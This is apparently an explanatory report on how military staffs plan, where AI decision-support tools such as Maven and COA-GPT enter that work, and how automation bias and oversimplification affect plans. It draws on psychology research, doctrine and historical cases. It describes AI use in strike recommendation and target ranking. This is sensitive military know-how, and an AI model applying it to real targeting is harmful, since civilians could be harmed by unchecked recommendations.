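# Automation bias and oversimplification in AI-assisted military planning

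## How military staffs plan and where AI tools enter

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers first studied it mainly in aviation, and later in medicine. In aviation, crews sometimes followed a faulty computer and ignored good information from other sources. The bias now matters to armed forces too, because military planners have begun to use AI decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend actions but leave the formal decision to a person.

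Planners made mistakes long before they had AI tools. A common one is oversimplification, which means leaving out part of a situation or plan that would have changed the decision. Researchers and officers disagree about how AI affects such errors. Some expect it to correct them, since a computer can go through more reports and draw up more options than a tired staff can. Others expect it to make them worse, because people may stop checking. Still others think the effect depends on training, the design of the tool and the habits of the command. All three views make claims about particular moments in a planner's work, so this section describes that work first.

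### The seven planning steps

In a large force, a staff of specialists in intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields does most of the planning and gives the commander options to choose from. The National Research Council notes in *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) that the Prussian army formalised this procedure in the early 1800s so that success would not depend on the rare tactical genius. Armed forces use different names for the stages, but the sequence in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) is typical. Suppose a force has to deploy by sea to a friendly country and stop an invasion.

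1. Initiation. A higher headquarters sends a directive. The planning group works out how much time it has, reviews what it knows about the country and lists the actors who matter. When headquarters plan one after another, each should use no more than a third of the available time, so that those below it can plan as well.
2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the mission involves. It takes each important fact, asks what follows from it, and then asks what to do about it. NATO's own example is a seaport with limited capacity: a large, heavy force cannot land there quickly, so other units should go ahead to enlarge the port, and the plan needs alternatives to it. The commander then confirms a short statement of who will do what, when, where and why.
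3. Development of courses of action. A course of action is one candidate plan for the mission, detailed enough to compare with others. The staff begins with the adversary's options and picks out the most likely and the most dangerous. It then sketches its own. The force might land everything at the main port, divide itself between two ports, or fly in light troops first and ship the tanks later.
4. Analysis and wargaming. Specialists examine each course of action from their own field. The staff then plays it through in cycles of action, reaction and counter-action, with some officers moving for the adversary, and records the weaknesses that appear.
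5. Comparison. The staff sets the courses of action side by side, using the same criteria with the same weights, and recommends one.
6. Decision. The commander may accept a course of action, change it, merge two of them or send the staff back to develop another.
7. Plan development. The staff turns the choice into a concept of operations and then into a detailed operation plan, from which subordinate commands work. Planning goes on after the orders go out, because the situation keeps changing.

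NATO allows staffs to shorten this procedure. They should wargame "whenever time permits", and in an emergency the commander may tell them to develop only one course of action. Both exceptions are reasonable when an attack is hours away, but they remove the comparison between courses of action on which the rest of the procedure depends.

### What doctrine requires of assumptions and options

No staff has all the information it needs, so to continue planning it makes planning assumptions, which are unproven claims that it treats as true. In the port example, the staff might assume that the host government will let the force use the harbour.

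NATO requires a planning assumption to be "logical, realistic and necessary for the planning to continue". A staff may not assume away a critical problem, for instance by ignoring a capability the adversary has or by expecting unrealistic success from its own side. "The enemy will not mine the harbour" would be an invalid assumption if the enemy has mines and a reason to lay them.

An assumption that passes is still provisional. The staff checks whether it creates a risk, and a reconnaissance team sent ahead to the theatre tries to confirm the key assumptions. If an assumption turns out to be false, the staff has to plan a branch, which is an alternative within the operation. The commander should also hear the assumptions again at the decision briefing, before choosing a course of action that rests on them.

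Each course of action must pass five tests. It must be feasible with the time, space and resources available. Its likely gains must justify the losses, including casualties and harm to civilians. It must be complete and consistent with doctrine, and it must accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. It must also differ enough from the other options to make its comparative advantages and disadvantages clear, a test NATO calls exclusivity. For example, landing at the main port on Monday and landing there on Tuesday would count as the same course of action. The staff must repair or drop any option that fails a test before the commander sees it.

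In practice, staffs have often fallen short of this. Jon Fallesen's 1993 review of hundreds of studies and reports on combat decision-making, which the National Research Council drew on, found that staffs failed to verify their assumptions and did not weight information by its quality. They often skipped wargaming or did it superficially. Many never produced several options, and when they produced three, people sometimes called them the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". The evidence is more than thirty years old, and Fallesen did not always consider a single option a fault, since experienced commanders often work that way. Still, it shows that written doctrine is a poor guide to what a staff would have done without AI, which is the fair comparison for any new tool.

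### Where AI tools enter

Decision-support software has existed since the 1970s, when it relied on hand-written decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from data. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that "military AI" covers so many kinds of software that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. It therefore helps to sort the tools by the planning step they serve.

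The best-known of these tools is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that the data-analytics company Palantir built for the Pentagon under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Military Times, a US defence news outlet, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in a single interface, classifies possible targets, and proposes weapons and strike packages. US forces used it in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. That year, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget, and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

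Fusing sensor and intelligence data helps staffs with initiation and mission analysis. It supports situation assessment, which involves finding out what is happening, what it means and what may follow. Maven and another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, both do this. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation as taking in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media. Image-recognition models then pick out vehicles, structures and changes in terrain, while language software searches text for hostile actors, places and intentions. Palantir claims that users can also set rules that trigger an alert. Much of what outsiders know about MetaConstellation comes from Palantir's marketing.

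Summarising and drafting tools can help at every step, because staffs rely on briefings and reports. Vendors advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for these tasks. Palantir offers MetaConstellation users a way to ask about its output in plain English. Military Times reported that in Maven, Anthropic's model Claude drafted a legal justification for each proposed strike. Summaries carry risk even though they seem the most harmless of these products, because the person or model writing them determines what readers will not see.

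Tools that generate and rank courses of action serve the third, fourth and fifth steps. Maven's strike packages are a fielded example at the smallest scale, a single attack. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case. An analyst picks a target and asks for options, and the software pairs the available aircraft with suitable munitions. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft overhead, and the software offers one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm to civilians. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. A course of action for a whole campaign is far larger and includes phases, supply lines, reserves and tasks for several subordinate commands.

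A staff nominates categories and sets of targets while it writes the plan, and continues to choose individual targets throughout the operation. Military Times reported that Maven, a fielded system, used Claude to rank targets by strategic importance.

In all four jobs, a person still authorises the action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that this is why the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. In an annex on future planning considerations, NATO asks planners to consider how far to use AI and machine learning in decisions and how to integrate AI support for targeting.

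### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, a targeting officer might approve a strike on a mobile crane that the software has labelled a missile launcher, although drone video on the next screen shows the crane lifting pipes. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A planner who reads only a machine's summary of forty reports may never learn that one described mines in the harbour.

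In planning, omission errors may be harder to catch. The officer looking at the crane can at least doubt the label, but the planner sees nothing wrong in the summary. It oversimplifies the situation by leaving out the fact that would have changed the decision.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgment. After one badly wrong fuel forecast, a logistics officer might stop using a tool that has been more accurate than his own estimates for months. A command that worries only about automation bias can push its staff into this error and get no benefit from a good tool.

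The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. An analyst who knew these numbers would treat a label from Maven as a lead to check, and would mostly work without it on a foggy day. The numbers may no longer describe the current system, and analysts can't calibrate their reliance on it without knowing its current accuracy.

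Users also cannot rely on the confidence score alone. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting system that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but gave a confidence score of 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

### Why a plan has no answer key

Researchers could calculate those percentages because someone could establish what each object really was. An analyst can check a label against a second sensor, request another reconnaissance flight or sometimes inspect the site afterwards. Advice about what an object is can therefore be clearly wrong, and an experimenter can count how often people follow wrong advice.

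Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets his operators face, because of camouflage. Even when a target is correctly identified, deciding whether to strike requires weighing the military gain against the likely harm to civilians, a judgment on which two competent officers may disagree.

A campaign plan is uncertain because it depends on how an opponent will respond. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A staff cannot answer a question such as "What will the enemy do?" with certainty, however much data it collects. Data on war are also scarce, so an AI system has few past cases to learn from.

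Most plans rely on predictions about both physical systems and an adversary's choices. How many vehicles a port can unload in a day is largely a question of physics and engineering, so the staff can check the software's calculation. A prediction about whether the adversary will attack the port, wait or negotiate is harder to check. A tool may therefore deserve trust on the unloading rate and much less on the enemy's actions, even when it presents both answers with equal confidence.

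The outcome of an operation does not show whether the staff chose the best course of action, because the force carries out only one and nobody sees how the others would have gone. The outcome also depends on luck and on how capable the opponent is, so a sound plan can fail and a careless one can succeed. Wargaming helps a staff find weaknesses in a plan, but NATO states that wargame results neither validate nor invalidate a course of action.

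Anyone assessing whether AI improves planning therefore has to look largely at the quality of the work, such as whether the options differed, whether the staff tested its assumptions, and whether someone noticed the report about the mines. These measures are indirect, and a staff that does well on all of them can still lose.

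## Why complexity pushes planners to oversimplify

Military doctrine calls for staffs to develop options that really differ and to check their assumptions. Many staffs do neither, even though trained officers know they should. Carelessness is part of the reason. But the numbers of possible plans and of ways each could fail also grow far faster than a group of people can think them through, so every staff has to simplify. Psychologists can explain fairly well which shortcuts people take, but they agree less about how much harm these do. Some researchers hold that experienced officers are right to consider few options.

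### An invented example

The force that has to land by sea and stop an invasion again serves as the example, with invented details and numbers. Its staff has six decisions to make: which port to use, when to land, which units go ashore first, how to protect the ships, where to hold the reserve, and how to supply the troops once they move inland. Each decision has three sensible answers, and any answer to one can go with any answer to the others, so there are 3⁶, or 729, possible plans, of which the staff will compare three.

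Many of the 729 make no sense, and an experienced officer would dismiss them at a glance. If that removes nine in ten, about 73 remain. At two hours of wargaming each, the staff would need six days of working around the clock to play them all, and it may have only one day.

The staff's preferred plan rests on eight assumptions, including that the host government will open its harbour and that the bridge inland will carry tanks. Each is 90 percent likely to be true, and they are independent, so whether one holds does not change the odds of the others. The chance that all eight hold is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. At least one will probably fail, even though an officer who looked at them one at a time would call each safe.

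The assumptions in a real plan are seldom independent. If one government decides about the harbour, the airfield and the roads, those three assumptions may all hold or all fail together. Counting them as one raises the chance that every assumption holds to 53 percent, but a single refusal then makes all three fail. Checking assumptions helps more, because if engineers and scouts confirm four of the original eight beyond doubt, the chance that the other four hold is 66 percent.

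Unless they calculate it, people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in such a chain will go right. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974) and named planning as an activity where it leads to unwarranted optimism.

### Limited memory and the first workable plan

Working memory holds information while people reason about it. In a 2001 review of experiments, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its capacity at about four items. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by asking people to interpret graphs in which several variables influenced one another. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five, people did no better than chance.

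The landing has six decisions that influence one another. The choice of port limits which units can go ashore first, and that order determines how many escorts the first convoy needs. Listing all six decisions on a whiteboard doesn't show how they interact, so the staff divides the problem. Logistics officers study the port, naval officers study the escorts, and each group treats the other's answer as fixed. Nobody asks whether the main port is still the best choice if most of the escorts arrive with the second convoy, so that option goes unexplored even though no individual has made a mistake.

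Conditions in the field reduce this capacity further. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (2000), a Swedish paper on tactical decision-making, army officer and psychologist Peter Thunholm argued that a planning method must not overload working memory. Thunholm drew on research indicating that time pressure itself takes up attention, leaving less for the problem.

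People who cannot hold all the options in mind have to search through them one by one and need a rule for when to stop. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon described the usual rule, which he called satisficing. People decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. Satisficing was part of his theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people reason sensibly but within the limits of their information, time and mental capacity. Simon did not consider satisficing a defect, because looking for the best option wastes effort when nobody can work out what it is.

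Officers appear to look for a minimum probability of success when they develop a course of action. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, a report for the US Army, Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996) asked officers whether they aimed for a particular probability. The officers typically looked for at least 70 to 80 percent.

In the invented example, the staff's first idea is to land everything at the main port. It estimates an 80 percent chance of success and stops looking, so it never draws up a two-port plan that might have reached 90 percent. It also has little reason to check the estimate, which might depend entirely on the host government opening the harbour, because the figure is already high enough and checking it can only create more work.

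Similarly, observers of US Army staffs saw planners examine one idea in more and more depth until they found a flaw, then back up and try another branch. According to the National Research Council, staffs often chose the option they thought of first.

### How the first picture hardens

Before a staff makes a plan, it gets a picture of the situation, usually from an intelligence briefing. Later judgments tend to stay close to that first picture, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, but the median answer was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

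Starting from a briefing is reasonable because it has some connection with the truth. The error is adjusting too little when new reports arrive. If the first briefing puts two enemy brigades near the port and later reports suggest five, the staff may settle on three.

People also tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think. In 1960 the British psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most of them guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason said yes to every such set, because the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong rule. To learn that their guess was too narrow, students had to try a set that it ruled out, such as 1, 2, 3.

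An intelligence section can make the same mistake. Suppose the staff believes the enemy will defend a river. It sends a drone to look for trenches along the bank and finds them. But an enemy who means to delay the landing force for a day and then withdraw would dig trenches too. Looking for empty fuel trucks behind the river would have helped distinguish the two plans. The staff has become more confident in its planning assumption without testing it.

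*Challenges to Creative Thinking* recommends one remedy, which is for officers to regularly meet well-informed people who work from other theories. The surprise of hearing a different view can make officers confront their own assumptions and accept that the same facts have other valid interpretations. The paper reports a study of 479 active-duty officers who attended a US military school between 2017 and 2019, which examined the beliefs they brought to situations with little information.

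### The commander's preference and the padded list

If a commander remarks on the first morning that the main port looks right, an officer who favours two ports has to argue against the superior who writes his appraisal. Deference is often reasonable, because the commander usually has the most experience. But it is harmful when officers stop mentioning facts that count against the preferred plan, because the commander then takes their silence for agreement.

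The staff still has to present several options. It already knows which one will win, so it writes that one carefully and adds others to make up the number. Fallesen's review recorded such options as the "look-alike" and the "throw-away." Here the look-alike could be the same landing two days later, and the throw-away could drop the whole force by parachute, without its tanks. The comparison chart then shows a clear winner, and the commander sees what appears to be a choice.

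If every serious option on such a list uses the main port, the staff has ignored the 486 combinations that use one of the other two. The options also all depend on the host government opening that port. Comparing them can't expose this risk, because a refusal would ruin them all equally. Even an honest comparison of good plans has this weakness if they all depend on the same untested assumption.

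Poor records make oversimplification worse. Drawing on Fallesen's review, the National Research Council reported that US Army staffs kept no record of the options they had considered and documented their assumptions inadequately. An officer at the decision briefing who wanted to know what the plan depended on might have had no list to consult.

The demand for three options can contribute to the problem. When Thunholm wrote, the Swedish army's method had 21 steps before the staff began to produce orders. Officers spent most of their training developing at least two enemy options and three fairly detailed ones of their own, as the method required, and then scoring their own against set criteria. They spent much less effort on analysing the situation, and Thunholm judged that they usually treated their initial information quickly and rather uncritically. A staff with only a few hours for both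 tasks can therefore follow the rule about options but neglect the one about assumptions.

### Time pressure and the missing tank army

Leddo and colleagues measured how a deadline affects planning. They gave 32 officers, from captains to lieutenant colonels, command of an imaginary division whose attack had stalled. The attack's prospects depended on whether an enemy tank army, the 14th, entered the division's sector. Continuing the attack had an estimated 80 percent chance of success if the army stayed out, but only 10 to 20 percent if it entered, in which case casualties could reach half the force.

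The maps and background books were five hours old, and officers had to infer the answer from a file of newer messages. They had to notice unit numbers in the reports, look them up in a book on the enemy's organisation, and work out which units belonged to the 14th Tank Army and where they were heading. The experimenters told half the officers at the start that the tank army would probably come, and the other half that it would not. Each group's messages showed the opposite of what it had been told. Half of each group had 45 minutes, and the rest had no time limit.

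With the deadline, 3 of 16 officers located the tank army, compared with 8 of 16 without it. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, but falls just short on a two-sided test. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its exact size is unreliable because the sample was small.

More strikingly, all of the other 21 officers assumed that the tank army would stay out of their sector, and 17 of them recommended an attack. Anchoring on the briefing cannot fully explain this, because the experimenters had told some of these officers to expect the tank army. Officers often say they are trained to plan for the worst case when they are unsure, but these officers settled an open question with the answer that allowed the mission to continue. The assumption happened to be right for those whose tank army had gone elsewhere,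 so they would have learned nothing from the outcome.

In the experiment, 15 of the 16 officers with a deadline designed a new course of action instead of adopting one that the scenario supplied, compared with 11 of the 16 without a deadline. That difference may be due to chance, but the result complicates the idea that hurried people simply take whatever plan is in front of them. The officers could produce new options under pressure. They had more trouble finding out what situation the options were for, and half failed at that even with unlimited time.

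### Dörner's simulated worlds

Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, since half the officers without a deadline also missed the tank army. In *The Logic of Failure*, first published in German in 1989, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner described his studies of people who had plenty of time and no superior to please. His participants governed imaginary places in a computer simulation, where each action had side effects and many effects were delayed.

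In one experiment, twelve people had complete authority over Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa, for ten simulated years. They could drill wells, improve medical care or supply fertiliser, and at six points they could collect information and make new decisions. Things usually went well at first. Better food and medicine let the population grow, but it then outgrew the food supply and famine followed. Only one of the twelve reached a stable outcome. Most had treated each problem separately and assumed that solving it would not affect anything else. As the experiment went on, they also asked fewer questions and made more decisions.

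A larger study gave 48 people the job of mayor of Lohhausen, an invented German town modeled with more than 2,000 variables, again for ten simulated years. Some mayors did well and others ruined the town, so Dörner could compare how they worked. The successful ones asked why things happened and tested their explanations. The unsuccessful ones treated an explanation as true as soon as they had thought of it and acted on it, like planners who don't check their assumptions.

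Most of these participants were students, none of them worked with a staff, and they were governing places they had never seen. Dörner's team also wrote the rules of the simulations, so any failure occurred in a world built on the researchers' ideas of how things connect. Experienced business executives did better than students in a similar simulation. That fits the view that experience protects people from some of these errors, but it doesn't show which kinds of experience do.

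### The advance to the Yalu

One plan in the Korean War failed because it assumed that China would not intervene in strength. In September 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army, and broke its offensive. His forces then pursued the enemy north towards the Yalu River, the border with China. In October MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention.

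Signs to the contrary accumulated. China had warned through India's ambassador that it would act if American troops entered North Korea. UN forces began capturing Chinese soldiers in late October, and in early November Chinese troops inflicted heavy losses on an American cavalry regiment at Unsan, then withdrew into the hills. MacArthur's headquarters took them for a limited force. Roy Appleman's *South to the Naktong, North to the Yalu* (1961), the US Army's official history of these months, reports that in late November the headquarters estimated their strength at between 40,000 and about 71,000 men. The real number was around 300,000. The Chinese marched at night and hid by day, so aircrews saw no troops, which seemed to confirm the low estimate.

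MacArthur opened what he expected to be the final offensive on 24 November. The Chinese attacked the next day, drove the UN forces back out of North Korea, and took Seoul in early January. MacArthur could have stopped at the narrow waist of the peninsula and held a shorter line, and the British government had proposed something similar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were uneasy but did not order him to halt. General Matthew Ridgway, who later replaced him, wrote that Inchon had given MacArthur such prestige that his superiors hesitated to challenge him.

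Hindsight makes the evidence look clearer than it was. The CIA had also considered a full Chinese intervention improbable in October, and MacArthur's critics had been wrong about Inchon. But a staff should worry most about an assumption like this one, because the whole plan depended on it and new evidence against it kept arriving. Before the offensive began, the plan needed a branch in case the assumption was false, such as a defensible line and a reserve.

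### The case for taking the first good option

In the thesis *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, Canadian Army major Rolls (2020) draws the opposite lesson from Inchon, using it as an example of sound intuition. MacArthur conceived the landing while standing on the bank of the Han River, drew on his own experience of amphibious operations, and persisted despite strong resistance from the Joint Chiefs. Rolls also describes General George Patton taking an hour and a quarter to plan his army's turn north during the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944. Rolls argues that the Canadian Army should add a faster, recognition-based method to the ones it already teaches.

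The theory behind this comes from Gary Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, whose recognition-primed model describes people who recognise a situation as typical, recognise a typical response, and test it by imagining what would happen. Bryant (2005), in *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, sets out the steps:

1. The decision maker compares the situation with ones met before.
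2. If it is familiar, a course of action that worked in the past comes to mind. If it is not, the decision maker looks for more information or tries to build a story that would explain the facts.
3. If there is doubt about the course of action, the decision maker plays it through mentally and looks for the point where it would fail.
4. A workable option goes ahead, with repairs if it needs them. An unworkable one gives way to the next that comes to mind.

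The decision maker never compares two options. This is satisficing, and how well it works depends heavily on which options come to mind first. An expert thinks of good plans first, so stopping early does little harm, whereas a novice's first idea is little better than a random draw from the 729 plans. Expertise also reduces the load on working memory, because an experienced officer can treat "a defended river crossing" as a single item where a novice has to keep track of ten.

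Klein and his colleagues developed the model from interviews with 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years of experience. They classified about four in five of the 156 decisions they examined as recognition. Studies of military officers found the same pattern. Bryant reports that commanders of US Navy air-defence cruisers used recognition in 95 percent of their judgments about what was happening. In 88 percent of cases they matched a few clear features, such as an aircraft's bearing or its response to warnings. They used mental simulation in 11 percent of cases, mainly the hardest ones.

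These percentages show how experts decide, but not whether their decisions were right. In a 1995 study of chess players, Klein and colleagues found that the first move a player thought of was usually much better than a random legal move. Fallesen's review provides some military evidence. In one study, officers who settled on a course of action early did no worse than others, and in another they did better. Commanders told researchers that careful planning and execution mattered more than which option they had chosen, and that deciding early left time for detail, rehearsal and alternatives in case something went wrong.

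The standard method has also been criticised because staffs compare their options before anyone knows in detail how each would work. The plan that looks best on a chart with six criteria may not be the one that would have been best after another day's development. Bryant cites an argument that the effort put into the two losing options is therefore largely wasted. Breaking a situation into separate factors can also hide a pattern that an expert would have recognised.

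Staffs can combine formal procedure with intuition. During an exercise, researchers saw a Canadian brigade staff follow the official sequence for the main stages and rely on intuition for individual tasks within them. The staff skipped many of the smaller steps and often returned to earlier ones, and the commander took part in most of the critical decisions.

Even when planners consider fewer options to save time, Bryant recommends that they explicitly analyse their untested assumptions. In one technique he describes, planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. In the landing example, someone would quickly say that the harbour was closed. Planners can find that weakness this way with only one plan, but they would miss it by only comparing three plans that use the same port.

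Examples such as Patton's and MacArthur's are weaker evidence than they seem. People remember brilliant snap decisions because they worked, and a thesis that collects successes doesn't show how often such decisions fail. Patton also kept his options open, leaving his planning session with three lines of attack, each with its own code word. MacArthur made both the fast decision at Inchon and the false assumption about China within a few months.

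### Thunholm's experiments

Thunholm turned these ideas into a staff planning method called Planning Under Time pressure and tested it against the method in Swedish Army Regulations. The staff first works out what it must accomplish, then assesses the situation and sketches possible concepts together with the criteria for success. It then develops a single credible plan, wargames it, and spends the remaining time on contingencies. An even quicker version skips the sketches of alternative concepts.

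*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006), a set of presentation slides, summarises two experiments comparing a new planning method with an old one. Officers decided significantly faster with the new method, by about 20 percent in tests with division-level planning groups. Decision quality was equal on average in one experiment and higher with the new method in the other. Officers using the new method were also more confident in their decisions and felt less time pressure. They rated it 5.1 for planning under realistic conditions, compared with 2.7 for the old method.

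The two experiments are direct evidence that a staff can skip the full comparison of three detailed options without producing worse plans. However, Thunholm tested a method he had designed himself, and the slides do not give the number of participants or explain how he scored quality. The new method also gives the commander a larger role, starts from a picture of the goal and reserves time for contingencies, and any of these differences could have improved the plans. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, as the case of the officers who missed the tank army suggests.

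Participants varied widely in when they committed to a course of action, but 90 percent did so before the point the method prescribed. If officers using a traditional method behave the same way, they do much of their formal comparison after they have made up their minds. That would explain the look-alike and throw-away options better than laziness does.

Sweden adopted the approach. According to the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the armed forces* (2021), Thunholm's 2003 dissertation became the basis of the armed forces' new planning method. Wallin notes in *Rethinking Military Planning* that Swedish forces use the method mainly at the lower tactical levels, and proposes developing it further for higher ones.

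### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Klein documented its successes. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and published the result in 2009 as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They concluded that both were right about different kinds of work. Intuition becomes reliable when similar cues in the environment usually lead to similar outcomes and people have had long practice there, with prompt, clear feedback, to learn what the cues mean.

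Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander who misreads one finds out within minutes. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition, and forecasters can work for decades without improving. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a baseless intuition can feel exactly like a sound one.

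Many tactical decisions resemble firefighting. A cruiser's crew can practise identifying aircraft hundreds of times and learn the answer each time. A platoon leader can attack the same kind of position repeatedly in exercises against a live opponent. Klein's case is strong for decisions like these, and forcing an experienced officer to write up two more options may waste time that the soldiers need for rehearsal. The Swedish preference for Thunholm's method at lower levels is consistent with this. But units learn from exercises only if they notice what is going on. In a 1992 analysis of US Army training centres that the National Research Council quotes, 59 percent of units did not track the battle quickly and accurately.

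Campaign planning is closer to political forecasting. A general may plan two or three large operations in a career, each against a different opponent, and learn the results months later, when luck and the enemy's mistakes make it hard to judge the plan. An intelligent enemy also studies what worked last time and changes the cues planners rely on. The errors that Dörner and Leddo's team observed are most dangerous here, and there is no special reason to trust a first idea. A staff at this level has more reason to explore fundamentally different options and to spend its limited time examining the assumptions that, if wrong, would make all of them fail.

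Level is only a rough guide, because one plan contains both kinds of judgment. A port officer who has unloaded a hundred ships can probably estimate the unloading rate in a few seconds. Nobody on the staff has had similar practice in predicting whether a particular government will open its harbour to a foreign army, so the staff should ask that government.

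## The case that AI tools correct planners' errors

Many advocates of AI planning tools start from the same human weaknesses that psychologists describe. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, observe that planners often oversimplify a complex situation to make it clear. Both are serving officers, and they hope that software can offset this habit. The argument has four steps:

1. A staff stops looking for better plans early because each further option costs hours of work. It leaves assumptions untested for the same reason.
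2. Software can draft an option in seconds, so looking further costs little.
3. A staff with such software can compare more options, redo its plan when the facts change, and use the software to challenge its assumptions.
4. That staff will leave out fewer of the things that would have changed its decision.

### Who makes the argument

In 2024 Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, then fellows at Harvard, urged the Pentagon to experiment aggressively with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks towards a goal without a person prompting each one. In the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, they predict that agents will combine more planning factors than people can, helping staffs produce more thorough and objective courses of action. They also hope that agents will reduce groupthink and "favor-chasing", which would help where officers shape the options to suit the commander.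 They report no trial of the technology.

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, has argued in several publications that AI tools can correct planners' errors. In American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), he argues that headquarters have grown so large to handle more information that extra people mostly add coordination problems, and that AI agents could make the staff smaller and more effective. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, imagine a logistics agent that notices iron, copper and coal prices moving as they did before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904, a pattern no tired officer would have looked for, and alerts other agents. But software that searches a century of prices will also find some resemblances by chance.

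Jensen's fullest statement of the case is *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report with Matthew Strohmeyer. It claims that smaller staffs with AI generate better options faster than large conventional ones. In three workshops with experienced officers, Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three designs for an AI-enabled staff, using scenarios of a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude then evaluated the designs, and all three ranked the same one first. Because the ranking covers only AI-enabled staffs, it can't establish that any of them beats a conventional staff. It also reflects language models' opinions of the designs rather than measurements of how the staffs perform. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US military. Scale AI's own *Agentic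 Warfare* calls for every major US wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it.

### What cheaper options would change

In the invented landing, a simulation that played one plan a minute would get through all 73 sensible plans in 73 minutes instead of six days. The officers could spend the rest of their day on the best few.

Generating more drafts raises the chance that at least one contains a much better idea than the staff's first. If each draft independently has a 10 percent chance of containing such an idea, three drafts have a 27 percent chance of including at least one, and thirty have a 96 percent chance. Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, makes a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, writing that a staff can typically evaluate two or three courses of action, while software could generate dozens from the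 same starting information.

The calculation works only if the drafts differ. Thirty versions of a landing at the main port are little more useful than one. Somebody also has to recognise the better plan, and reading thirty plans for ten minutes each takes five hours. Fast drafting therefore moves much of the work from writing plans to judging them, so the advocates' case depends on software that helps with both.

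Faster drafting should also make plans easier to change. If the host government closes the harbour, the staff can correct one line of its instructions to the AI tool and have new drafts within minutes. Officers may also find it easier to drop a plan that took ten minutes than one that took ten hours, because spending that long on a plan gives them a strong motive to believe it can still work.

### How COA-GPT drafts and revises a plan

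Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe an early system that shows how a language model can produce a course of action. They built it at the US Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023 that newer models have long since overtaken. They did not retrain the model. Everything it needed to know about the mission went into the prompt, the text that a user gives a model before it responds. The procedure had five steps:

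1. The researchers wrote standing instructions. These told the model to act as a commander's assistant, listed the commands it could give to units, and included short excerpts of doctrine, such as the names of six forms of manoeuvre.
2. The planner added the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position. One version also took a map image. A staff could include its planning assumptions as well.
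3. The model generated a plan with a name, a short account of the strategy, and one command for each friendly unit. Other software drew the movements on a map.
4. The planner commented in ordinary English, for example by asking for the aircraft to attack a different target, and the model generated a revised plan.
5. Once the planner approved a plan, a simulation played it several times and reported a score and the losses on each side.

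A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on its training and the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo did not simulate the battle as it wrote, so its first draft was more like an officer's first idea than the best plan found in a long search. The standing instructions asked it to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinct from the others, much as doctrine requires. But a model can write a convincing sentence about feasibility without calculating how long the tanks need to reach the bridge. The plans were properly tested only in the simulation, which ran after approval.

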